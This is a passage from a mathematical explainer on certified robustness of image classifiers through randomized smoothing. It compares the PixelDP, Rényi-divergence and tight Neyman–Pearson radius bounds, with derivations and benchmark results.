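$L$ only sets the amount of noise, and each image receives its own certified radius, which can be smaller or larger than $L$. On ImageNet, the network built for $L = 0.1$ had a certified accuracy of 59% at an L2 radius of 0.09, so it certified most of the images it classified correctly. The network built for $L = 0.3$ had a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2. As far as Lecuyer and colleagues knew, nobody had certified any accuracy against L2 attacks on a dataset of this size before.

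These radii are small. A distance of 0.09 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 23 on the 0–255 scale, or about 530 of the image's 268,000 values by 1 each. Changing every value by 1 would take a distance of about 2.

More noise gave lower certified accuracy at small radii and higher at large ones. On CIFAR-10, the $L = 0.1$ network overtook the $L = 0.03$ network at a radius of 0.03, and the $L = 0.3$ network overtook both at 0.14. The second crossing is about where we'd expect, because the $L = 0.1$ network has $\sigma \approx 0.25$ and the PixelDP formula can't certify any radius above $0.57\sigma \approx 0.145$.

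All the PixelDP figures date from 2018. In 2025, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, measured on 100 test images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*).

### Results against actual attacks

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of the stated size. To get an upper bound, Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images per experiment with Carlini and Wagner's method, which uses the network's gradients to search for a small change that makes it misclassify the image. Random noise can make such attacks fail by making the gradients erratic, so the researchers averaged the gradients over 20 noise draws at every step.

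On ImageNet, attacks of L2 size 0.5 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 11%, while the $L = 0.1$ network stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended network got nothing right, while the $L = 0.1$ network still got 30% right. Both sizes are far larger than any the PixelDP formula can certify for this network. We can't tell from this experiment whether the network was much more robust than the proof could show or whether a stronger attack would have done more damage.

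Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP on CIFAR-10 with a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on attacked images. That training method gives no certificate, but they considered it the only best-effort defence that nobody had yet broken. The two networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy (87.0% and 87.3%) and did about equally well against L2 attacks up to size 1.2. The comparison favours PixelDP somewhat, because Madry and colleagues had trained their network against L-infinity attacks.

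A system can also use certificates to act only on predictions with a large enough radius and refer the rest to a person. With a radius threshold of 0.05, PixelDP answered for more than 60% of the images and got 93.9% of those answers right. Under attacks up to size 1.1, its answers were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Madry and colleagues' network, but that network had to answer for every image, including the hard ones that PixelDP could skip.

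On SVHN, PixelDP was compared with an earlier certified defence by Wong and Kolter. Their method required too much computation for large networks, so their largest released model had only two convolutional layers and a small fully connected one. It classified 79.6% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.1% for the $L = 0.1$ PixelDP network. Under L2 attacks of size 0.5, the Wong and Kolter model's accuracy fell below 20%, while PixelDP's stayed above 55%. Much of this advantage comes from PixelDP being able to use a larger network. Wong and Kolter had also designed their defence for L-infinity attacks rather than L2 ones.

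PixelDP did poorly against L-infinity attacks. Such an attack can change all $n$ pixel values by the full amount $t$, which gives an L2 distance of $t\sqrt{n}$. An SVHN image has 3,072 values, so an L2 certificate must reach about 0.56 to cover an L-infinity attack of size 0.01. Wong and Kolter certified 59.3% of SVHN images at that L-infinity size. PixelDP matched this percentage only at an L2 radius of 0.1, more than five times too small. The gap was smaller under actual L-infinity attacks. PixelDP was slightly ahead of Wong and Kolter's network at size 0.015 (58.8% to 57.1%) but behind at size 0.03 (22.8% to 32.7%). On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' network beat PixelDP by 8 percentage points at size 0.01.

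### The cost of repeated runs

The noise layer added only about 1.5% to the time of each training step, but prediction slowed much more. One run took 0.01 seconds per image, and Lecuyer and colleagues found that certifying a prediction typically took about 300 runs, or 0.42 seconds, which is 42 times slower. For a label without a certificate, 25 runs were enough, which took about three times as long as one run.

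Later certificates use far more runs, usually 10,000 to 100,000 per image according to Lin and colleagues. PixelDP would have gained little from that many, because 300 unanimous votes already give a radius of $0.54\sigma$ and its formula cannot exceed $0.57\sigma$ with any number of runs.

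## How did Rényi divergence give a larger radius?

Li and colleagues replaced the pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ with a single number, the Rényi divergence between the noisy copies of two images. They first computed this divergence for images a distance $r$ apart, then showed that the divergence between the two label distributions can't be larger. Finally, they found the smallest divergence at which another label could win. If the divergence between the noisy copies is below that minimum, the label can't change at distance $r$.

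### The divergence between two noisy images

Suppose an attacker moves the image $x$ to $x'$, a distance $r$ away. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so only the coordinate along the line from $x$ to $x'$ matters. Put $x$ at 0 and $x'$ at $r$ on that line. For continuous distributions the sum in the definition of Rényi divergence becomes an integral:

$$\int \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha (z-r)^2 + (1-\alpha) z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) dz.$$

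Completing the square gives

$$\alpha (z-r)^2 + (1-\alpha) z^2 = (z - \alpha r)^2 - \alpha(\alpha - 1) r^2.$$

The part with $(z - \alpha r)^2$ is an ordinary Gaussian density, which integrates to 1. What remains is $\exp\left(\alpha(\alpha-1)r^2/2\sigma^2\right)$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\alpha - 1$ gives

$$D_\alpha = \frac{\alpha r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The formula for the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ is exact and holds at every distance between their means, unlike the classical formula behind PixelDP. At a distance of $\sigma$ and order 2, for example, the divergence is 1.

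### From noisy images to labels

By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the label distributions at $x'$ and $x$ is also at most $\alpha r^2/2\sigma^2$.

For $\alpha > 1$ the inequality follows from convexity. The quantity inside the logarithm is an average, over the noisy copies of $x$, of the density ratio between the two distributions raised to the power $\alpha$. Grouping the noisy images by label replaces each ratio with its group's average. The power of an average is at most the average of the powers, so grouping can't increase the quantity. Grouping usually reduces it, because a label carries much less information than a noisy image, and the certified radius is smaller as a result.

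### The smallest divergence that can change the label

Let $P = (p_1, \dots, p_k)$ be the label probabilities at $x$ in decreasing order, so $p_1 = p_A$ and $p_2 = p_B$, and let $Q$ be the label probabilities at $x'$. Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues gives the smallest $D_\alpha(Q \| P)$ at which label 1 can lose its lead.

With only two labels, label A loses its lead when its probability falls to one half. In the running example, with $p_A = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 2$, the sum in the definition at that point is $0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 \approx 25.25$, and its logarithm is 3.23. At order 2, a perturbation of size $r$ produces a divergence of at most $r^2/\sigma^2$, so the label cannot change as long as $r$ is below $\sqrt{3.23}\,\sigma \approx 1.80\sigma$.

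With more labels, the attack can also change the probabilities of the others, so we need the cheapest $Q$ among many. For $\alpha > 1$ this means minimising

$$\sum_i q_i^{\alpha} p_i^{1-\alpha}.$$

If $Q$ gave a less likely label more probability than a likelier one, swapping the two values would reduce the sum. The cheapest $Q$ therefore keeps the original order as far as it can. Label 1 may not lead, so it ties with label 2. (An exact tie is the boundary case, since an arbitrarily small further change puts label 2 ahead.)

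Call the tied probability $q_0$. The probabilities must satisfy $2q_0 + q_3 + \dots + q_k = 1$, so we introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for this constraint and set the derivatives to zero:

$$\alpha q_0^{\alpha-1}\left(p_A^{1-\alpha} + p_B^{1-\alpha}\right) = 2\mu, \qquad \alpha \left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)^{\alpha-1} = \mu \quad (i \ge 3).$$

The second equation shows that all the labels from the third onwards change by the same factor, which we can call $c$. Substituting into the first gives $q_0 = cM_{1-\alpha}$, where

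$$M_{1-\alpha}(p_A, p_B) = \left(\frac{p_A^{1-\alpha} + p_B^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

This is a generalised mean of $p_A$ and $p_B$. Order 1 would give the ordinary average, order 0 gives the geometric mean, and order $-1$ gives the harmonic mean. The more negative the order, the closer the mean is to the smaller of the two.

The probabilities add up to 1 when $c = 1/S$, with $S = 1 - p_A - p_B + 2M_{1-\alpha}$. The sum we were minimising then equals $S^{1-\alpha}$, so the smallest divergence is

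$$-\ln\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2M_{1-\alpha}(p_A, p_B)\right).$$

For example, suppose A has probability 40%, B has 10%, and several less likely labels share the rest. At order 2, the tie with the smallest Rényi divergence from these probabilities gives A and B 19.5% each and multiplies every other label's probability by 1.22.

Li and colleagues gave only the solution, while *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) includes the steps. Both papers have a sign error in the intermediate values, but the final formula is correct.

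The lemma considers only complete label distributions, whose probabilities add up to 1, so it excludes the impossible combination of probabilities that limits the PixelDP certificate in the running example.

### The certified radius

The label can't change if $\alpha r^2/2\sigma^2$ is below the smallest divergence from Lemma 1. Solving for $r$ and choosing the best order gives the theorem of Li and colleagues:

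$$R = \sup_{\alpha > 1}\ \sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2\left(\frac{p_A^{1-\alpha} + p_B^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)}.$$

Cohen and colleagues restate this formula in an appendix, but with the last exponent as $1-\alpha$ instead of $1/(1-\alpha)$ and the factor ½ outside the power. In the running example, their version would certify an unlimited radius as $\alpha$ grows, which is clearly wrong.

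The order $\alpha$ appears only in the proof, like $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in PixelDP, so we can choose it separately for each image. A higher order raises the divergence needed to change the label, but it also raises the divergence that the noise allows. For $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the best order is about 1.4:

| Order $\alpha$ | Divergence needed to change the label | Certified radius |
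|---|---|---|
| approaching 1 | 1.61 | $1.80\sigma$ |
| 1.4 | 2.55 | $1.91\sigma$ |
| 2 | 3.23 | $1.80\sigma$ |
| 5 | 3.74 | $1.22\sigma$ |

As $\alpha$ approaches 1 (the Kullback–Leibler case), the radius with two labels and $p = p_A$ becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}.$$

Order 2 gives the same expression, and the best order lies between the two. The choice of order matters little here, because the simple expression gives a radius only 6% below the best one.

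With $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of $1.91\sigma$ is an L2 distance of 0.48. It covers a change of 122 (on the 0–255 scale) to one pixel value, or of 12 to each of 100 pixel values. The PixelDP formula covered changes of 35 and 3.5 from the same measurements. The difference grows as the classifier becomes more confident:

| $p_A$ (with $p_B = 1 - p_A$) | PixelDP radius | Rényi radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
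| 0.75 | $0.181\sigma$ | $0.540\sigma$ | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | $0.390\sigma$ | $1.032\sigma$ | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | $0.555\sigma$ | $1.908\sigma$ | 3.4 |
| 0.999 | $0.569\sigma$ | $2.576\sigma$ | 4.5 |

The Rényi radius grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1 and $p_B$ approaches 0, because the expression inside the logarithm approaches 0.

Li and colleagues compared the two formulas over a range of values of $p_A$ and $p_B$, using a grid search to find the best $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for PixelDP. The Rényi radius was always larger, and more than twice as large when $p_A$ and $p_B$ were far apart. They mention no upper limit on $\varepsilon$, so the search may have gone beyond 1, where the classical formula is not guaranteed to hold. Going beyond 1 would have favoured PixelDP, but in the running example it would raise the PixelDP radius only to $0.80\sigma$.

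Their comparison covers only cases where $p_A + p_B$ is at least 0.2, which is always true with ten labels. With a thousand labels, PixelDP can certify a larger radius than the Rényi formula. For example, if A has probability 5% and no other label has more than 0.1%, PixelDP certifies $0.33\sigma$ and the Rényi formula certifies $0.27\sigma$. Such cases affect few certificates, because researchers now commonly estimate only $p_A$ and set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which certifies nothing unless $p_A$ is above 1/2.

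### The same argument with Laplace noise

Li and colleagues used Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ for attacks measured in the L1 norm. As in the PixelDP proof, an L1 change of size $L$ multiplies the density of any noisy image by at most $e^{L/\lambda}$, so the Rényi divergence of infinite order is at most $L/\lambda$.

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the generalised mean in Lemma 1 becomes the smaller of the two probabilities, $p_B$. The divergence needed to change the label is therefore $-\ln(1 - p_A + p_B)$, and the certified L1 radius is

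$$R_1 = -\lambda \ln(1 - p_A + p_B).$$

For Laplace noise with two labels, the Rényi bound equals the tight bound, which is $3.91\lambda$ in the running example, compared with $2.30\lambda$ for PixelDP. The Rényi bound is looser than the tight bound for Gaussian noise.

With more than two labels, the formula can fall below PixelDP's. If label A has probability 40% and label B has 10%, it gives $0.36\lambda$, while PixelDP's gives $0.69\lambda$. The proof uses only the divergence of $Q$ from $P$, which at infinite order limits how much any label's probability can rise. PixelDP also limits how much the top label's probability can fall, which helps when that label starts with less than half the probability.

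After Cohen and colleagues published their larger L2 radius, Li and colleagues cited the Laplace result as an advantage of their own method. They expected the argument behind that radius to be difficult to extend to other norms, because it seemed to need noise that is the same in every direction. But *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* later gave tight L1 radii, without using Rényi divergence, for a family of noise distributions that includes Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise.

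### Other measures of divergence

The three-step argument also works with other measures that satisfy the data-processing inequality. Hayes repeated it with Gaussian noise for five such measures, some of them closely related to Rényi divergence. The chi-squared divergence is $e^{D_2} - 1$, so it gives the same radius as order 2, and the Hellinger distance corresponds to order ½. In the running example, the Hellinger distance certifies a radius of $1.43\sigma$.

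Hayes ranks Kullback–Leibler divergence below both of these because of an error. The formula Hayes uses for the divergence between two Gaussians gives twice the correct value, which makes the certified radius too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. (It would be correct for noise of variance $\sigma^2/2$.) With two labels, the correct radius equals the chi-squared one.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. With two labels, A is safe if the total variation distance between the noisy images is less than $p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This gives a radius of $1.05\sigma$ at $p_A = 0.9$, slightly more than the Rényi radius of $1.03\sigma$. At $p_A = 0.99$ it gives only $1.32\sigma$, because the bound is the same however rare the other label was to begin with. (Hayes's printed formula omits a factor of ½ and would give $4.65\sigma$.)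 Hayes's conclusion that Rényi divergence is the best of these measures holds for confident predictions, but the simpler total variation argument certifies a larger radius when $p_A$ is below about 0.9.

### Stability training

Besides deriving a larger radius for the same $p_A$, Li and colleagues changed the training to raise $p_A$ itself under noise. They adapted stability training, an existing method that adds a penalty to the training objective when the network's output on a noisy copy of an image differs from its output on the original. Noise training, the simpler alternative, treats noisy copies as extra training images.

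They plotted certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with and without stability training, which gave a significant improvement on both. Other groups later found the same pattern. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), switching a CIFAR-10 network from noise training to stability training reduced ordinary accuracy by roughly 3% but improved certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13%.

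Stability training also helps with uniform noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* reports that, on ImageNet against L1 attacks, stability training raised certified accuracy from 55% to 60% at radius 0.5 and from 25% to 39% at radius 4. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) lists the work of Li and colleagues as one way to train a better base classifier, alongside ensembles of networks and training on adversarial examples.

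### What Li and colleagues certified

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and the CIFAR-10 network had seven. On MNIST with $\sigma = 0.7$, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 51% at an L2 radius of 1.4. The PixelDP formula can't certify any radius above 0.40 at that noise level. Certified accuracy was higher than PixelDP's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also compared their results with a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues, which certifies a network by analysing its layers. One version uses a single network, and the other uses a cascade of networks trained one after another. The radii were 1.58 for MNIST and 36 on the 0–255 scale (0.14) for CIFAR-10:

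| Method | MNIST, certified | MNIST, unaltered images | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

The cascade certified more of the MNIST images, but it misclassified nearly a fifth of the unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, the noise-based method was better on both measures. Its training also doesn't depend on the attack size, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their networks for a particular size. Their certificates, however, involve no sampling, so unlucky noise draws can't make them wrong.

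Li and colleagues also attacked their networks directly and compared them with TRADES, a defence that trains on adversarial examples and gives no certificate. To compute the attacks, they averaged gradients over many noise draws, as Lecuyer and colleagues had. Their method did slightly worse than TRADES against small attacks and better against larger ones, especially in L2 distance. We'd expect this, since the noise makes some images harder to classify even without an attack, and it helps only when the attack is large enough to fool the TRADES network.

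Accuracy under these attacks was noticeably higher than the certified accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that their bound might not be tight, or that stronger attacks might still appear. Cohen and colleagues soon proved a tight bound, which confirmed that the earlier one was loose but didn't rule out stronger attacks.

### Robustness defined by divergence

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues made Rényi divergence part of the definition of robustness in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (February 2019), which came out the same month as Cohen and colleagues' paper. They studied a network that adds noise and returns the label from a single run instead of averaging over many runs.

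In their definition, such a network is robust at an image $x$ if no change of size at most $L$ moves its output distribution by more than $\varepsilon$ in a chosen divergence. A further parameter allows this condition to fail for a small share of images. If the chosen divergence is Rényi divergence, the definition is close to Rényi differential privacy, with nearby images as neighbours. Pinot and colleagues developed this connection in a later note. They preferred Rényi divergence because it is easy to compute for common noise distributions and bounding it also bounds total variation, Hellinger distance and several other measures.

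Their first theorem covers noise from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions whose density has the form

$$\exp\left(\langle t(z), \theta\rangle - u(\theta) + k(z)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of parameters, $t$ and $k$ are fixed functions of the noise $z$, and $u(\theta)$ makes the total probability 1. If a bounded shift in $z$ can change $t$ and $k$ only by bounded amounts, the log density also changes by a bounded amount. This bounds the divergence of infinite order, and therefore of every lower order. For Laplace noise, $t$ is the L1 norm of $z$ and $\theta$ is $-1/\lambda$, so an L1 shift of $L$ gives $\varepsilon = L/\lambda$, as before.

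Gaussian noise belongs to the exponential family but fails this condition, because a shift can change its density by an unlimited factor in the tails. Pinot and colleagues therefore treated it separately and obtained the bound $\alpha r^2/2\sigma^2$, with a more general version for noise that differs between directions. As in PixelDP, the noise can go after any layer, and the bound then depends on the sensitivity of the layers before the noise.

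The second theorem limits how much accuracy an attack can cost. Let the risk be the probability that a single noisy run returns the wrong label, averaged over the data. If the network is robust at every image with parameter $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{risk under attack} - \text{risk} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[e^{-H(x)}\right],$$

where $H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the entropy of the label distribution at $x$, a measure of how uncertain the label is. The attack can add at most the probability that a run on the altered image and an independent run on the original give different labels. They agree with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least $\exp\left(\sum_i p_i \ln q_i\right)$, and that exponent equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence minus the entropy. The divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives the result.

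Suppose every image has two possible labels with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The entropy is then 0.056. For an attack of size $0.5\sigma$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.125, and the theorem limits the loss of accuracy to 17 percentage points. For an attack of size $\sigma$, the limit is 43 points. Even with no attack, the formula allows a loss of 5 points, because two independent runs on the same image can disagree. The bound is quite loose, but it covers the accuracy over a whole dataset and applies to a network that runs only once per image.

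Pinot and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from $-1$ to 1. Without noise, the network correctly classified 95.8% of unaltered images but only 3.4% of images under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, accuracy was 82.4% on unaltered images and 52.3% under the attack.

They also compared noise of standard deviation 0.32 with Madry and colleagues' training method. The two networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images (87.6% and 87.3%). Under an L2 attack, the noisy network classified 51.2% of images correctly and Madry and colleagues' network 46.8%. Under an L-infinity attack, the figures were 56.6% and 45.6%.

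The attacks averaged their gradients over 80 noise draws at every step, and Pinot and colleagues expected the advantage to shrink if an attacker used many more draws. Their theorem holds for any number of draws, but it guarantees much lower accuracy than they measured.

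## Why did both bounds fall short of the largest provable radius?

In the running example, the PixelDP argument certifies a radius of $0.555\sigma$ and the Rényi argument certifies $1.908\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $2.326\sigma$ is the largest radius that any proof can certify from the same probabilities. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes both earlier bounds as sound but slack, meaning that their certificates are correct but their radii are smaller than they could be. We can compare the earlier proofs with the tight one to work out how much radius each step loses.

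### The tight bound

Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$, and let $\Phi^{-1}$ be its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.326$, because a standard Gaussian variable falls below 2.326 with probability 99%. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that the smoothed classifier returns A at every image closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

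With two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_A) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so the radius is just $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The proof of the two-label case starts with a fixed attack that moves $x$ to $x'$, a distance $r$ away. Many base classifiers return A with probability $p_A$ on noisy copies of $x$. We want the one that returns A least often on noisy copies of $x'$. If A keeps its majority for that classifier, it keeps it for all the others.

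Let $t$ be the position of a noisy image along the line from $x$ to $x'$, with $x$ at 0 and $x'$ at $r$. The attack makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. The ratio of the new density to the old one is

$$\rho = \exp\left(\frac{rt}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on $t$ and increases with it. The worst classifier has to use the label A on a region of probability $p_A$, and it does the most damage by choosing the images that the attack makes rarest. These are the images with the smallest $t$. The region is therefore a half-space $H$, whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the attack. Its probability under noise around $x$ must equal $p_A$, so the boundary lies at $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

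A short calculation confirms that no other classifier is worse. Let $X$ and $Y$ be noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$, let $h(z)$ be the probability that the base classifier returns A on the noisy image $z$, and let $k$ be the value of $\rho$ at the boundary of $H$. Let $1_H$ equal 1 inside $H$ and 0 outside. Then

$$\Pr[f(Y) = A] - \Pr[Y \in H] = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho(X)\,(h(X) - 1_H(X))\right] \ge k\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(X) - 1_H(X)\right] = k\,(p_A - p_A) = 0.$$

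The inequality holds at every point. Inside $H$, the difference $h - 1_H$ is zero or negative and $\rho$ is at most $k$. Outside $H$, the difference is zero or positive and $\rho$ is at least $k$. In both cases, replacing $\rho$ by $k$ cannot increase the product $(h - 1_H)\rho$.

Along the line, $Y$ has a Gaussian distribution centred at $r$, so it falls in $H$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

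This is the lowest probability that label A can have after the attack. It exceeds one half exactly when $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which proves the theorem. In the running example, an attack of size $\sigma$ can at worst reduce A's probability from 0.99 to 0.908, an attack of size $2\sigma$ can reduce it to 0.628, and an attack of size $2.326\sigma$ can reduce it to one half.

The calculation is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose a statistician receives one noisy image and has to decide whether it came from $x$ or $x'$, with at most a 1% chance of wrongly answering $x'$ when the truth is $x$. By the lemma, the test with the best chance of detecting $x'$ answers $x'$ whenever the density ratio is above some threshold. A base classifier with $p_B = 0.01$ is a test that meets the 1% limit, if we read label B as the answer $x'$. An attacker wants label B to be as likely as possible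 at $x'$, and the lemma gives the highest probability it can have there.

With more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma twice. One half-space gives the lowest probability for A, and a second one, on the far side of the line, gives the highest probability for a rival:

$$p_A' \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad p_B' \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

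Setting the two bounds equal and solving for $r$ gives the general formula. If A has probability 40% and no other label has more than 10%, it gives a radius of $0.514\sigma$, compared with $0.459\sigma$ from the Rényi formula and $0.214\sigma$ from PixelDP. Cohen and colleagues mention that two other groups later derived the same theorem by showing that $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

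### What "tight" means

For any change $v$ longer than $R$, some base classifier has the observed $p_A$ and $p_B$ at $x$ but loses label A at $x + v$. The proof constructs this classifier, which returns A on the first half-space, B on the second and other labels in between. The two half-spaces don't overlap as long as $p_A + p_B \le 1$, so a single classifier reaches both worst cases at once. Anyone who knows only $p_A$, $p_B$ and $\sigma$ can't rule this classifier out, so they can't certify a larger radius, or even a single change longer than $R$ in any direction.

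Some real classifiers reach the bound. If the base classifier separates two labels with a flat boundary, adding noise doesn't change its answers, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. An adversarial example then lies just beyond the radius.

For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier returns B on a short interval around 0 and A everywhere else. With $\sigma = 1$ and an interval from $-0.613$ to $0.613$, label A has probability 0.54 at $x = 0$, and the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1. But moving $x$ away from 0 makes B less likely, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. Widening the interval slightly can make the certified radius arbitrarily small while the true radius stays infinite.

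Certifying a larger radius requires measuring something else about the network. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also sample the base classifier under a second noise distribution, which contains only fairly small noise. The worst-case half-space would mislabel some of these less noisy images too, so a network that labels them all correctly can't be that half-space, and a larger radius follows. They prove that if the network makes no mistakes on a fixed share of the smallest noise draws, a suitable kind of noise certifies a radius of at least $0.02\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for images with $d$ pixel values, provided $d$ is large enough. For $d = 268{,}000$ this would be about $10\sigma$. In their experiments with 100,000 samples per image, the extra measurement gave consistently larger radii than the Neyman–Pearson bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem of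 Cohen and colleagues, which covers only what follows from $p_A$ and $p_B$.

### The three radii compared

For two labels, in units of $\sigma$, the three proofs give:

| $p_A$ | PixelDP | Rényi | Tight | PixelDP as share of tight | Rényi as share of tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.235 | 0.674 | 0.842 | 28% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.555 | 1.908 | 2.326 | 24% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.569 | 2.576 | 3.090 | 18% | 83% |

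With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the tight radius is an L2 distance of 0.58. This covers a change of up to 148 (on the 0–255 scale) to one pixel value, compared with 122 for the Rényi bound and 35 for PixelDP.

Cohen and colleagues also compared the bounds on ImageNet by plotting the certified accuracy of one smoothed classifier, with $\sigma = 0.25$, under each of the three formulas. The network and the noise were the same, so any difference comes from the proofs.

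With $p_B$ set to $1 - p_A$, all three radii increase with $p_A$, so the three formulas rank the images in the same order. Their certified-accuracy curves are therefore one curve stretched horizontally by different amounts, starting at 67%, the accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 0.5, which is $2\sigma$, the tight bound requires $p_A \ge 0.977$ and certifies 49% of the images correctly. The Rényi bound requires $p_A \ge 0.9925$ at that radius, so it certifies only images whose tight radius is at least 0.61. The PixelDP bound certifies no images at radius 0.5, and at radius 0.1 it certifies only images whose tight radius is at least 0.33.

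Sampling limits all three curves on the right. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image are labeled A, the lower confidence bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the largest possible radius is then 0.14 for PixelDP, 0.81 for the Rényi bound and 0.95 for the tight bound.

Larger radii need more noise. With $\sigma = 1$, Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of the ImageNet images at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. (Their summary table lists $\sigma = 0.5$ for radius 2, but with that much noise 100,000 draws can't certify more than 1.91, and their full results give $\sigma = 1$.)

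### PixelDP's value of $\delta$ is about twenty times too large

Most of PixelDP's loss comes from the classical formula for Gaussian noise. At PixelDP's certified radius of $0.555\sigma$, with $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives $\delta = 0.246$, but the smallest valid $\delta$ is 0.013.

Balle and Wang showed how to compute the smallest valid $\delta$ for a given $\varepsilon$. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the output distributions for two neighbouring inputs, with densities $p$ and $q$. The privacy inequality requires $P(S) - e^{\varepsilon} Q(S) \le \delta$ for every set $S$ of outputs, so the smallest valid $\delta$ is the largest value of the left-hand side. Each output $y$ in $S$ contributes $p(y) - e^{\varepsilon} q(y)$, so the left-hand side is largest when $S$ contains exactly the outputs for which this is positive. These are the outputs whose privacy loss, $\ln(p(y)/q(y))$, exceeds $\varepsilon$.

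For two Gaussians a distance $L$ apart, the privacy loss is itself Gaussian, with mean $L^2/2\sigma^2$ and a variance of twice that. The worst set is a half-space, as in the proof of the tight bound, and its probabilities under the two distributions give

$$\delta = \Phi\left(\frac{L}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{L}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{L}{2\sigma} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{L}\right).$$

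For every $\varepsilon \ge 0$, the noise satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if and only if $\delta$ is at least this large. No simple formula gives $\sigma$ in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so Balle and Wang find $\sigma$ by binary search. *mind the gap* (2026) describes the result as the optimal Gaussian, although noise of another shape may still do better.

At $L = 0.555\sigma$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the exact formula gives $0.0637 - 2.718 \times 0.0188 \approx 0.0126$. The classical proof loses a factor of about 20 in two steps:

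- It drops the subtracted term, so it requires the privacy loss to exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it raises $\delta$ from 0.0126 to 0.0637.
- It replaces the remaining Gaussian probability with a simple upper bound, which raises $\delta$ from 0.0637 to 0.246.

If we use the correct Gaussian probability but still omit the subtracted term, the certified radius rises from $0.555\sigma$ to $0.886\sigma$. Restoring the subtracted term raises it further, to $1.32\sigma$. Neither change alters the rest of PixelDP's argument, including its condition $p_A > e^{2\varepsilon}p_B + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta$.

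The best $\varepsilon$ also changes from 1 to 0. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the privacy inequality bounds the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, and the exact formula becomes $\delta = 2\,\Phi(L/2\sigma) - 1$. PixelDP's condition reduces to $p_A - p_B > 2\delta$, which here means $\delta < 0.49$, or $L < 1.32\sigma$, the same radius that the total variation argument gave directly.

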